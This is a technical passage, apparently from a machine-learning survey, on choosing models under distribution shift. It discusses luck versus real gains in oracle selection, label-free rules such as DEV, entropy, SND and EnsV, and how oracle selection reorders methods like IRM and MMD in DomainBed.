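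Because the comparison is with a random pick, the 0.040 includes real differences between the configurations, which an ordinary validation set could also have detected. Roth separates these from noise with a second experiment, which reports the best of 10 random seeds instead of the average. The seeds don't change the method, so Roth treats the whole gain from picking among them as noise and subtracts it from the gain from picking among configurations. By this estimate, noise accounted for about 90% of the advantage at the median dataset size and only 8% at 100,000 rows. The remaining 0.035 or so on the largest datasets arises because some algorithms suit the data better than others.

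The direction agrees with the best-of-$k$ calculation, in which luck matters less as the data grow but real differences remain. The percentages are less certain, partly because Roth did not check the assumption that all seeds give equally good models. The gain from picking seeds also falls from 0.059 at 2,000 rows to 0.007 at 5,000, whereas noise that shrinks with the square root of the sample size would fall only to about 0.037. The survey used 239 datasets at 2,000 rows and about 150 larger ones at 5,000, which may explain much of the drop.

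### When researchers build on earlier test scores

In the cases so far, the pool was fixed before anyone saw a test score. Luck can distort the results far more if a researcher uses the scores to decide what to try next. Mania and colleagues compare the theoretical limits for $k$ models and $n$ test items. The error in the scores is on the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$ if the models are fixed in advance, but it can reach $\sqrt{k/n}$ if they depend on earlier scores.

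Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how this happens with random labels. They generated 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in both. They then combined the 500 that correlated most strongly in the training set into one classifier. Its accuracy on the holdout set was over 63%.

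Picking the best of 10,000 random classifiers would have given only about 52% accuracy on a holdout set of that size. The analyst did much better by combining hundreds of small chance patterns in the same data. A researcher who redesigns an adaptation method each time they check its target accuracy is in a similar position, even if the final paper compares only 20 configurations.

Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout, which gives the analyst only limited information about the holdout set. Their procedure, Thresholdout, answers each request for a score as follows:

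1. It computes the score on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds some random noise, it returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget is used up, it stops answering.

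As in differential privacy, the noise limits how much any single example can affect the answers. Hardt (2015) explains in *The reusable holdout* that the permitted number of uses grows roughly with the square of the number of holdout examples. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. When 20 of the attributes carried information about the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

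Thresholdout would use up its budget faster on a shifted target. It draws on the budget only when training and holdout scores disagree, but source and target accuracy often differ widely, as in Zaveri's experiments with sketches. Nearly every request would then count against the budget, unless the researcher had a better first guess of target accuracy than the source score. A reusable holdout protects only against adaptive overfitting, so the researcher would get reliable target scores but would still be using target labels to choose the model.

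### Why a shift changes the answer

The reassuring result of Fregonara and colleagues depends on validation data from the same distribution as the test data. Under a shift, the validation data come from the source, so V and U can be different configurations and the value of target labels can be nonzero. Unlike adaptive overfitting, that value does not shrink as the test set grows.

Luck and knowledge are hard to tell apart on CIFAR-10.1 without a separate sample. Accuracy was about 8 points lower than on CIFAR-10, so the new images seem to differ somewhat. When Fregonara and colleagues selected configurations on the CIFAR-10.1 labels and reported accuracy on the same images, they got 86.55%, about 0.4 points more than with ordinary validation. Some of this gain may come from knowledge of the new images, but by the best-of-30 calculation, luck could add up to 1.6 points on a test set of that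 size, so it could also explain the whole gain.

Rankings are also less reliable under a shift. In the experiments without one, the architectures on a benchmark gained similar amounts from test-set selection, so their order hardly changed. Under a shift, the value of target labels depends on how badly the label-free rule chooses for each method, which can vary widely. On the signals with misleading low frequencies, oracle selection added about 2 points for ERM and 49 for IRM. Luck can't explain the 49-point gain, because even with only 100 test signals, it would add about 9 points to the best score among 20 equally good configurations.

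## How can a model be chosen without target labels, and is there a limit to how well this can work?

How much target labels help depends on how well a model can be chosen without them. Label-free rules replace target accuracy with another measure, such as accuracy on other data, the confidence of the predictions or the agreement between candidate models. Each rule relies on an assumption about the target data and can choose badly when that assumption is false.

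### Rules that use labelled source data

The simplest rule is source validation, which assumes that the candidate with the highest source accuracy is also the best on the target. That was false for the signals with misleading low frequencies. Source accuracy also doesn't measure how adaptation changes a model's predictions on the target. For example, a method can ruin predictions on drawings without affecting those on photographs.

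Low source accuracy can still be a warning sign. Musgrave and colleagues discarded every candidate whose source accuracy was below 98% of the source-only model's. They derived this threshold from the models with the best target accuracy, so even this filter made some use of target labels.

Importance weighting corrects source validation by giving more weight to source examples that are typical of the target. Suppose 80% of the source photographs show daytime scenes and 20% show night scenes, while the target has the opposite proportions. Candidate A is right on 95% of day scenes and 70% of night scenes, and candidate B is right on 88% of day scenes and 90% of night scenes. A scores higher in ordinary source validation, by 90.0% to 88.4%. If each night photograph counts four times and each day photograph a quarter, the weighted accuracies are 75.0% for A and 89.6% for B, which are also their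 accuracies on the target.

In general, let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the probabilities of input $x$ in the source and the target, and let $\ell(x)$ be the model's expected loss on that input. The weight is $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$, and

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[w(x)\,\ell(x)] = \int \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(x)\,p(x)\,dx = \int \ell(x)\,q(x)\,dx = \mathbb{E}_{q}[\ell(x)].$$

The weighted source loss therefore equals the target loss on average. This requires covariate shift, meaning that the same input has the same label probabilities in both domains. It also requires that every target input can occur in the source.

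Even when both conditions hold, the estimate can be very noisy. With 100 validation photographs, the 20 night scenes carry 80% of the weight, so a few mistakes on them can largely determine the result. When the source is photographs and the target is drawings, the second condition fails because no photograph looks like a pencil sketch, so $p(x)$ is zero for most of the target and the weight is infinite.

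Deep embedded validation (DEV), which You, Wang and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, computes the weights from a model's features instead of the raw images. Features are the numbers by which a network represents an image internally, and adaptation often makes those of the two domains more alike. For each candidate, the team

1. extracts the features of the source and target examples;
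2. trains a small classifier to tell source features from target features;
3. gives each source validation example the weight $w = \frac{n_s}{n_t} \cdot \frac{P(\text{target} \mid \text{features})}{P(\text{source} \mid \text{features})}$, where $n_s$ and $n_t$ are the numbers of source and target examples;
4. averages the weighted losses and corrects the average for chance variation in the weights.

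The correction uses the fact that correct weights average 1. If $L$ stands for the weighted losses, $W$ for the weights and a bar for the mean, then

$$\text{DEV} = \bar{L} + \eta(\bar{W} - 1), \qquad \eta = -\frac{\text{Cov}(L, W)}{\text{Var}(W)},$$

and the team picks the candidate with the lowest value.

DEV assumes that the same features imply the same label in both domains, but adaptation can break this assumption. Suppose a method gives drawn dogs the same features as photographed cats. The model then classifies the drawn dogs as cats, but DEV measures only its loss on the cat photographs, which is low, and gives it a good score.

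DEV can also fail numerically. If the weights hardly vary, $\text{Var}(W)$ is close to zero and the score can become extremely large. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022) propose DEVN, a variant with rescaled weights, in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*.

Reverse validation tests how well the source labels can be recovered from a candidate model's predictions on the target. For example, suppose a candidate has been adapted from labelled photographs to unlabelled drawings. Researchers use it to label the drawings, then adapt a second model in the opposite direction, from the drawings with their predicted labels to the photographs without their labels. The candidate's score is the second model's accuracy on the photographs, measured against their true labels.

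Reverse validation assumes that the first model's mistakes will lower the second model's score, but the two models' mistakes can cancel out. If the method matches drawn dogs with photographed cats, the first model labels the drawn dogs as cats. If the second model repeats the mismatch, it correctly labels the photographed cats as cats and gets a high score. Reverse validation also doubles the training time, and it normally compares whole training runs, so the team needs another rule to choose a checkpoint.

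### Rules that use predictions on the target

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. For class probabilities $p_{ic}$ on target example $i$,

$$H(p_i) = -\sum_{c} p_{ic} \log p_{ic},$$

which is zero when the model puts all its probability on one class and highest when it spreads it evenly. The rule picks the candidate with the lowest average entropy on the target. It assumes that confident predictions are more often right.

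A model can also be confidently wrong. Saito, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Tune it the Right Way*, built a small example in which the source had two classes and the target only one. An adaptation method that matched the two distributions pushed many target points into the class the target lacked. The adapted network misclassified these points with high confidence, so it had lower entropy than the better network trained only on the source.

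The risk is greatest when the training method minimizes entropy, because low entropy then shows only that the training worked as intended. Cygert and colleagues tested one such method, TENT, on a benchmark of corrupted photographs. They found that settings chosen using entropy scored 5.3%, while those chosen by the oracle scored 60.2%. They had more success with selection rules that measured something other than the training objective.

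Information maximization (IM, also called InfoMax) adds a reward for variety. Its score is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions:

$$\text{IM} = H\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(p_i).$$

A high score requires confident predictions that are spread over the classes. For example, suppose that the team has ten unlabelled drawings, five of cats and five of dogs, and three candidates:

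- The collapsed model gives "cat" a probability of 99% on every drawing.
- The useful model gives "cat" 90% on five drawings and "dog" 90% on the other five, and is wrong about one cat and one dog.
- The swapped model makes the opposite prediction to the useful model on every drawing, with the same confidence.

Each prediction from the collapsed model has an entropy of $-0.99\ln 0.99 - 0.01\ln 0.01 = 0.056$. The average prediction is the same as each individual one, so IM is zero. Each prediction from the useful model has an entropy of $-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.1 = 0.325$. Its average prediction is 50% for each class, which has an entropy of $\ln 2 = 0.693$.

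| Model | Accuracy | Average entropy | Entropy of average prediction | IM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed | 50% | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |
| Useful | 80% | 0.325 | 0.693 | 0.368 |
| Swapped | 20% | 0.325 | 0.693 | 0.368 |

The collapsed model has the lowest entropy, 0.056, so selecting by entropy picks it. IM ranks that model last but can't distinguish the useful model from the swapped one, because IM measures how predictions are distributed, not whether they are correct.

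IM also favours predictions that are balanced across classes. If the ten drawings showed nine cats and one dog, a model that got all ten right with 90% confidence would have an IM of 0.146. A model that mistook four of the cats for dogs, with the same confidence, would split its predictions evenly and score 0.368.

Musgrave and colleagues proposed two other scores in their 2022 paper. Batch nuclear-norm maximization (BNM) sums the singular values of the table of predictions, and this sum is large when predictions are confident and varied. ClassAMI groups the target images into clusters by their features and measures how well the predicted classes match the clusters. Like IM, neither score changes if a model swaps the names of two classes, so neither can detect that error.

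Saito and colleagues designed soft neighborhood density (SND) to detect the kind of damage that entropy missed in their example. It assumes that target images with similar features belong to the same class, so a good model should place each image in a dense group of similar ones. With $f_i$ as the feature vector of image $i$, scaled to length 1, the team computes

$$P_{ij} = \frac{\exp(f_i \cdot f_j / \tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(f_i \cdot f_k / \tau)}, \qquad \text{SND} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i} P_{ij} \log P_{ij}.$$

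$P_{ij}$ is large when image $j$ is among the nearest neighbours of image $i$. Saito and colleagues use the model's class probabilities as the features and set the constant $\tau$ to 0.05, which gives distant images almost no weight. The entropy is high when an image has many neighbours at about the same distance, and the rule picks the candidate with the highest SND.

The highest possible SND, however, goes to a model that gives every image the same output. With 1,000 drawings in ten classes of equal size, a perfect and fully confident model gives each drawing 99 equally close neighbours, so its SND is about $\ln 99 = 4.6$. A collapsed model gives each drawing 999 such neighbours, so its SND is $\ln 999 = 6.9$. Saito and colleagues therefore require that the model also do well on the source training data. This isn't sufficient, because a model can classify photographs correctly and still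 collapse on drawings. In the 2021 experiments of Musgrave and colleagues, SND was no better than guessing at selecting models, even after the 98% filter.

Consistency under augmentation compares a model's predictions for an image with those for altered copies of it. Cygert and colleagues altered colours, added noise and blurred the images. The assumption is that these changes don't affect the correct label, so a good model's predictions should hardly change. A collapsed model again gets a perfect score. A model that reliably mistakes drawn wolves for dogs also scores well, because it makes the same mistake on the altered copies.

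### Agreement between candidates

The rules so far score each candidate separately, but ensemble-based validation (EnsV), introduced by Hu, Luo and colleagues in *Towards Reliable Model Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2024), uses the whole pool. It averages the class probabilities of all $m$ candidates for each target image, treats the most probable class as if it were the true label, and picks the candidate that agrees with these labels most often. EnsV needs only predictions on the target and can work without full probabilities. In *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025), it was the only one of five existing rules that the researchers could apply to models that output just a class.

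EnsV assumes that the candidates' mistakes largely cancel out in the average. Hu and colleagues describe it as certified to avoid the worst model in the pool. Their proof concerns the negative log-likelihood, the loss $\ell = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability given to the true class. This function is convex, so

$$\ell(\text{ensemble}) < \text{average } \ell \text{ of the candidates} < \ell(\text{worst candidate}).$$

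The inequality applies to the ensemble, but the proof doesn't cover EnsV's next step, which is to select a single model. Suppose a pool for the ten drawings of cats and dogs contains three collapsed models, which give "cat" 99% every time, and two good models, which get every drawing right with 90% confidence. For a drawn dog, the average probability of "dog" is $(3 \times 0.01 + 2 \times 0.90)/5 = 0.366$, so the ensemble labels it a cat. The collapsed models agree with the ensemble on all ten drawings, while the good models agree with it on only five, so EnsV picks a collapsed model, the worst choice available. The inequality still holds, because the ensemble's average loss is 0.53 and the collapsed models' is 2.31.

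Hu and colleagues acknowledge that EnsV can fail when most of the models in the pool are poor. They also expect trouble when the pool contains just one good and one bad model, or when all the candidates are about equally good.

EnsV nevertheless has a strong record in their experiments. In 131 adaptation tasks where the source and target had the same classes, it never picked the worst candidate, while SND did so 33 times, entropy 15 times and IM 9 times. On the 110 of these tasks where they tested source-based rules, source validation picked the worst candidate 16 times, DEV 9 times and reverse validation twice. Most pools had seven candidates, so a random choice would have picked the worst about 19 times in 131 tasks and 16 times in 110. By this measure, source validation was no better than chance and SND was worse. On Office-Home, EnsV's choices averaged 70.4% over six adaptation methods,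 compared with 70.7% for the best candidates and 60.3% for the worst.

These pools contained versions of one method at a time. Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, address the harder case where a hospital has to choose the method as well. Pooling everything could let one method with many similar checkpoints dominate the average, so they build the reference labels in two steps:

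1. Within each adaptation method, every one of several label-free rules nominates its favourite checkpoint.
2. For each target image, the team averages the predictions of all the nominated checkpoints and takes the most probable class as the reference label.

They then choose the checkpoint that agrees best with the reference. They compute agreement separately for each reference class and average the results, so that a rare disease counts as much as a common finding.

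Across seven tasks with brain scans and chest X-rays, the selected models averaged 84.5% balanced accuracy, compared with 81.5% for the best single rule, DEVN. The oracle gap fell from 9.3 to 6.4 points. Averaging the predictions of all checkpoints, without any nominations, gave 83.0%, so simple agreement accounts for about half of the improvement. All seven tasks had two classes, and the method may work differently with more.

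The remaining 6.4 points probably include some luck, because the oracle chose among more than 1,000 checkpoints using the same target images on which its accuracy was measured. In one of the brain-scan tasks, each test fold had only about 78 images.

Agreement can't reveal a mistake that most of the candidates share. If most models in the pool mistake drawn wolves for dogs, the reference labels contain the same mistake, and a model that recognises the wolves scores lower for recognising them.

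### Using labels from another dataset

A team can also tune hyperparameters on a different, labeled dataset and apply the same settings to its own target. Cygert and colleagues tuned most of their methods on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs, and used another corrupted dataset when ImageNet-C was itself the target. This approach assumes that good settings carry over from one shift to another, but they cite earlier work which found that the hyperparameters of existing TTA methods often don't carry over.

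The organizers of VisDA, a competition in adapting models from synthetic to real images, used the same idea. As You and colleagues describe, the organizers had to keep the target labels secret, so they released a labelled validation set that differed from both the source and the target.

Some papers instead use the same hyperparameters for every task in a benchmark without explaining where they came from. You et al. suspect that researchers chose them with target labels on one task and reused them on the others. If so, the result on that task is an oracle result, while the results on the others are closer to label-free selection.

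Another version transfers a selection rule instead of the settings. Ensemble-based model selection, which Musgrave and colleagues describe, fits a linear formula that predicts target accuracy from five signals, including entropy and source accuracy. Fitting the formula requires an adaptation task with labelled target data. Without labels for the new target, the team can't check whether the formula still works there.

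### Two deployments that look the same

All these rules can fail, and Jhawar and Wang (2026) prove in *When Is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable from Unlabeled Evidence?* that in some situations no rule can avoid such mistakes. They consider a team that must choose one action from a fixed list, such as keeping the source-only model or applying a particular TTA method. The team sees evidence that includes no target labels, and its regret is the extra error of its chosen action compared with the best one. Apart from sampling noise, this regret is the oracle gap.

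Suppose two possible deployments produce exactly the same distribution of evidence, but each has a different single best action. A rule that uses only this evidence must choose each action with the same probability in both deployments. If it picks the best action for the first deployment with probability $a$ and the best action for the second with probability $b$, then $a + b \leq 1$. When the two deployments are equally likely, the rule is right with probability $(a+b)/2$, so it makes the wrong choice at least half the time on average.

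Jhawar and Wang give an example with three types of input, which make up 45%, 25% and 30% of the data. The label is 0 or 1. The source-only model (KEEP) predicts 1 for the first type only, and the adapted model (ADAPT) predicts 1 for the second type only. The two deployments, World A and World B, differ in how often the true label is 1:

| Input type | Share of the data | Label is 1 in World A | Label is 1 in World B |
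|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45% | 25% | 75% |
| Second | 25% | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| Third | 30% | 18.75% | 6.25% |

In World A, KEEP is wrong on 75% of the first type, 67.5% of the second and 18.75% of the third, so its error rate is

$$0.45 \times 0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.675 + 0.30 \times 0.1875 = 0.5625.$$

The same calculation gives the other error rates:

| | KEEP | ADAPT | Cost of the wrong choice |
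|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 0.5625 | 0.2500 | 0.3125 |
| World B | 0.2100 | 0.5275 | 0.3175 |

The inputs are the same in both worlds, and each model makes the same predictions in both. Entropy, IM, SND and EnsV would therefore give each model the same score in World A as in World B, however many unlabelled examples the team collected.

If a rule picks KEEP with probability $k$ and the two worlds are equally likely, its average regret is

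$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[0.3125\,k + 0.3175\,(1-k)\right] = 0.15875 - 0.0025\,k.$$

This is lowest when $k = 1$, so the best rule is to always keep the source-only model. Its average regret is 0.15625, so no label-free rule can average less than 15.6 percentage points below the oracle.

A limit remains even when deployments look only approximately the same. Total variation distance (TV) is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If two deployments are equally likely and have different best actions, any rule chooses wrongly with probability at least $(1 - \text{TV})/2$, which is 40% when TV is 0.2.

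Jhawar and Wang present the theorem as an application of a classical statistical argument. The theorem doesn't establish how often real deployments come in such pairs.

### The same images in a different order

To see whether this happens with real TTA methods, Jhawar and Wang used CIFAR-100-C, a set of small corrupted photographs in 100 classes. They compared five actions: keeping the source-only model or applying one of four TTA methods. They built 270 pairs of deployments. The two deployments in each pair contained the same images, one in random order and the other in a correlated order.

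The best action differed in 157 of the 270 pairs. Jhawar and Wang classed 82 of these reversals as strong, so some of the others may be near ties. Order matters because a TTA method updates the model on a few images at a time. If a batch contains mostly one class, the method can treat the unusual mix of classes as a change in the images and adjust the model wrongly.

A rule that ignores order, such as the average entropy of the source-only model over all the images, gives both members of a pair the same score, so it must be wrong about at least one of them whenever their best actions differ. On DomainNet-126, which contains photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches, the best action differed in 33 of 36 pairs.

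Jhawar and Wang obtained the missing information without labels by computing 11 numbers that describe how the source-only model's predictions change over the stream. On DomainNet-126, a selector using these numbers found the best action in 93.3% of deployments, with an average regret of 0.03 points, compared with 45.6% and 1.93 points for a selector using only statistics that ignore order. The task was unusually simple because the source-only model was best in every correlated deployment.

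The order-aware selector's advantage disappeared when the deployments on CIFAR-100-C were randomized instead of built as matched pairs. Its regret was 0.34 points, compared with 0.21 for an order-blind selector. Extra evidence helps only if it distinguishes deployments that need different actions.

### When the best choice can be identified

In the reordered-images example, the rule failed because it ignored useful evidence, so a better rule could close the oracle gap. In the two-world example, the evidence contains nothing useful, so no label-free rule can close all of the gap. The gap can therefore include a part that better rules could close and a part that only target labels or further assumptions could close.

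Xiong and colleagues used a label-free rule to reduce the oracle gap from 9.3 to 6.4 points, so such a rule can recover at least 2.9 points on those tasks. The remaining 6.4 could reflect luck in the oracle's choice, a rule that still needs improvement, or information that only labels would supply. A benchmark result doesn't show how much each contributes. A gap of zero on one target also doesn't prove that a rule is reliable. For example, always choosing KEEP matches the oracle in World B but loses 31 points in World A.

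Jhawar and Wang also prove the converse. A single choice with zero regret in every deployment compatible with the evidence exists if and only if some action is best, or tied for best, in all of them. The team doesn't need to know which deployment it faces, or even how accurate any model is. If ADAPT had the lower error rate in both World A and World B, choosing it would be safe even though its accuracy would remain unknown.

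Assumptions help by ruling out some of the deployments. Under covariate shift, for example, the labelled source data could distinguish World A from World B. If the source contains all three types of input and 25% of the first type have label 1, World B is impossible.

*Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (Weill and Wang, 2026) turns this assumption into a selection rule with a mathematical guarantee. Weill and Wang split the labelled source data into two batches, train the candidates on one and use the other to build a separate model that predicts labels for the target. They then use these predicted labels to select a candidate. They prove bounds on the selected model's excess error on the target for a family of models that includes kernel versions of linear and logistic regression. The guarantee requires covariate shift, and unlabelled target data alone can't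 show whether that assumption holds.

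## Can oracle selection create a lead for one method and erase another's?

A label-free selection rule can pick good models for one training method and poor ones for another. Switching from such a rule to oracle selection can therefore change the gap between two methods' scores and sometimes reverse their ranking.

Suppose a new method M competes with ERM. Let $U$ be a method's target accuracy under a label-free rule, and $g$ the number of points it gains when the researcher switches to the oracle. The new method's lead under the oracle is then

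$$\underbrace{(U_M - U_{\text{ERM}})}_{\text{lead under the label-free rule}} + \underbrace{(g_M - g_{\text{ERM}})}_{\text{difference in gains}}.$$

Oracle selection leaves one method's lead over another unchanged only if both methods gain equally from it. Fregonara and colleagues found roughly equal gains when the data had not shifted. Domain generalization is a good test of what happens under a shift, because researchers in that field have run the same methods under several selection rules.

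### Nine methods under three selection rules

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz first released their DomainBed results in July 2020, with nine methods. The version published at a conference in 2021 has 14 methods and different numbers. The figures below come from the July 2020 version unless otherwise noted.

Besides ERM and IRM, the nine methods include CORAL, MMD, DANN and C-DANN, which train the model to produce similar features across source domains. Group DRO gives more weight to source domains with larger errors. Mixup trains on blends of images from different domains, and MLDG simulates the shift during training by treating some source domains as if they were new.

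The seven datasets contain 31 domains in total, and each domain served once as the target. For every method and target, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz

1. trained models with 20 random hyperparameter settings;
2. chose one setting by training-domain validation, one by leave-one-domain-out validation and one with the oracle;
3. measured the target accuracy of each choice;
4. repeated everything three times with new settings, initial weights and data splits.

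The experiments required training 45,900 networks. Because the experiments were repeated, the standard errors include random variation in the hyperparameter search, which many papers ignore. Adaptive overfitting can't explain the differences between the selection rules, because this oracle chose models using target examples separate from those used for evaluation.

### How IRM gained a lead

Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits coloured red or blue, which a model must sort into two classes. The digit's shape matches the label 75% of the time in every domain, while its colour matches the label 10% of the time in one domain, 20% in another and 90% in the third.

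| Target domain | ERM, training-domain validation | IRM, training-domain validation | ERM, oracle | IRM, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour matches 10% | 72.7% | 72.0% | 72.3% | 72.7% |
| Colour matches 20% | 73.2% | 73.2% | 73.1% | 72.8% |
| Colour matches 90% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 30.0% | 65.2% |
| Average | 52.0% | 51.8% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM is 0.2 points behind ERM with training-domain validation but 11.7 points ahead with oracle selection, which raises IRM by 18.4 points and ERM by only 6.5. The standard errors are below half a point, so chance is not a plausible explanation for IRM's lead.

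The whole lead comes from the third domain. When that domain is the target, colour usually indicates the opposite class in both source domains from the one it indicates in the target. As with the signals with misleading low frequencies in *WOODS*, a model that learns the source colour rule scores higher on the source domains than one that uses shape, so source validation selects it, but it scores only 10% on the target. When either of the other domains is the target, colour indicates opposite classes in the two source domains, so it is of little use in training and both methods learn to rely on shape.

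Leave-one-domain-out validation didn't help either method on the third domain, where both scored 10.0%. With only two source domains, each trial model trains on just one, so IRM can't compare domains to find out whether a feature is reliable. A model that relies on colour also does well on the left-out source domain, because colour correlates with the label in the same direction there.

IRM's training produced models that relied mainly on shape, but a user without target labels would have picked a model that scored about 10%, the same as with ERM.

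The result on this one domain also changes the overall ranking. The next table gives each method's average over the seven datasets. The last column, newly calculated from the published dataset scores, leaves out Colored MNIST.

| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle | Oracle, without Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% | 71.0% |
| Mixup | 67.1% | 63.6% | 69.0% | 70.8% |
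| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% | 70.7% |
| MLDG | 66.8% | 64.2% | 69.1% | 70.8% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% | 70.4% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% | 69.8% |
| C-DANN | 66.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% | 69.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% | 69.0% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% | 69.6% |

IRM rises from eighth place under training-domain validation to second under the oracle, 0.3 points ahead of ERM. Without Colored MNIST, IRM comes last, almost 2 points behind ERM, and MMD drops from first to fifth.

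The average weights each dataset equally, so IRM's 11.7-point lead over ERM on Colored MNIST adds 1.7 points to its overall average. That just outweighs the 1.5 points it loses on the other six datasets together. IRM's advantage comes from one artificial domain out of 31, but a reader who saw only the oracle averages might conclude that IRM is slightly better than ERM in general.

### How MMD lost one

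The opposite happened on Terra Incognita, a collection of about 25,000 wildlife photographs from automatic cameras at four locations. Each location is a domain, and the model has to recognise animals at a location left out of its training data.

| Selection rule | ERM | MMD | MMD's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 47.2% | 49.3% | 2.1 points |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 46.2% | 46.3% | 0.1 points |
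| Oracle | 52.7% | 52.7% | 0 points |

The oracle raised ERM's accuracy by 5.5 points and MMD's by 3.4, which erased MMD's lead. Most of the difference between these gains came from location L38. There, switching from training-domain validation to the oracle raised ERM's accuracy from 42.5% to 48.7%, while MMD's fell from 47.0% to 46.7%. So ERM's 20 settings included good models for L38 that training-domain validation had not selected.

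Users have to select models without target labels, so if the 2.1-point lead is real, they would get a better model from MMD. Oracle selection would then hide this advantage by removing a difficulty that users face. However, the evidence for this lead is much weaker than the evidence for IRM's. Under training-domain validation, MMD's score has a standard error of 1.4 points and ERM's has one of 0.4, so the lead is only about one and a half times its own standard error. The lead also almost disappeared under leave-one-domain-out validation, which uses no target labels either.

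### What changed in the published version

The published results, for which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained about 58,000 models, give a better idea of which findings are stable. On Colored MNIST, IRM's lead over ERM grows from 0.5 points under training-domain validation to 9.9 under the oracle. The lead of VREx, one of the new methods, grows from 0.3 points to 9.2. The effect therefore recurs in a second set of runs and with a second method.

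IRM's lead in the overall oracle average does not recur. IRM averages 66.9% and ERM 68.7%, largely because IRM's score on DomainNet, a set of images in six styles, fell from 36.0% to 28.0%. MMD no longer leads on Terra Incognita under training-domain validation, where it scores 42.2% and ERM 46.1%. Another new method, SagNet, shows a similar reversal on Terra Incognita, from 2.5 points ahead of ERM to 0.5 behind. This reversal is also uncertain, because the standard errors under training-domain validation are 1.0 points for SagNet and 1.8 for ERM.

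Oracle selection does not always change the winner. In the published version of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's paper, CORAL has the highest average under all three selection rules. It leads ERM by 0.9 points with training-domain validation, 0.5 with the oracle, and 1.8 with leave-one-domain-out validation, although they state that no method beats ERM by more than one point. They found none of the improvements over ERM statistically significant.

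### Why methods gain different amounts

One reason is that some methods are more sensitive to their hyperparameters. Suppose that a steady method's settings give target accuracies spread evenly between 64% and 70%, and a sensitive method's between 54% and 74%. Suppose also that source validation is no better than picking at random. The expected accuracies are then:

| | Random choice | Best of 20 settings |
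|---|---|---|
| Steady method | 67.0% | 69.7% |
| Sensitive method | 64.0% | 73.0% |

The steady method leads by 3 points when selection is random, but the sensitive one leads by 3.3 points with oracle selection. Oracle selection favors methods whose results vary widely because it counts only the best result, while a user may get any of the others.

Real methods differ a lot in this respect. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (Napoli and Borin, 2026) compared 12 alternatives to ERM on recognising activities such as walking or climbing stairs from a phone's motion sensors. When the target was a new dataset, VREx averaged 7.0 points below ERM over all the settings tried, and ERM++, an improved version of ordinary training, only 0.8 below.

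The number of hyperparameters also matters. In DomainBed, ERM's search on photographs covers the learning rate, batch size, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network). IRM adds two more, the strength of its penalty (from 0.1 to 100,000) and the number of updates before the penalty takes full effect (from 1 to 10,000). DANN adds at least five to ERM's list, but every method gets 20 trials.

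More hyperparameters can help a method under the oracle by producing more varied models, or hurt it because 20 trials cover a larger space more thinly and may miss the good settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that most of the methods behave like ERM at some settings, for instance when an extra penalty is close to zero, so an oracle with a large enough search should rarely rank such a method below ERM. Twenty trials were evidently not enough for IRM on DomainNet, where it scored 36.0% under the oracle, compared with 41.6% for ERM, in the July 2020 results.

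The third factor is how well source validation suits each method. On Colored MNIST it failed to select IRM's best models, and on Terra Incognita it seems to have worked better for MMD than for ERM. Oracle selection can also help ERM more than a specialised method. Over the six datasets other than Colored MNIST, it raised ERM's average by 1.2 points and IRM's by only 0.5.

### Target knowledge in the search range

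A comparison can favour one method even if every researcher selects by source validation. Yu and colleagues, like Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, worry that researchers may use knowledge of the target to narrow the search range. DomainBed's standard procedure requires training 60 models for each method and target, so researchers have a practical reason to narrow the search. If they narrow it this way only for their own method, target labels give that method an advantage over the baselines.

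Changing the search range can also be legitimate. When Yu and colleagues used the usual range for the strength of MMD's penalty, the training loss did not go down, a problem they could see without any target labels. They therefore made the range ten times lower. In the published DomainBed results, MMD had scored 23.4% on DomainNet, with a standard error of 9.5 points. With the lower range it scored 39.3%, the same as ERM. They had also changed the pretrained network and some other details, so the new range may not account for the whole improvement.

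Yu and colleagues measured how much a researcher could gain by choosing hyperparameters with target labels, and whether testing on several domains at once would reduce that gain. They did not measure how much information leaks through search ranges in published work. They split the six domains in each of DomainNet and NICO++ into two groups of three, trained on one group and tested on the other. The oracle then chose one configuration for each set of one, two or three target domains. The table gives the oracle's advantage over source validation in percentage points.

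| Target domains | One at a time | Two together | Three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quickdraw, real, sketch | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clipart, infograph, painting | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
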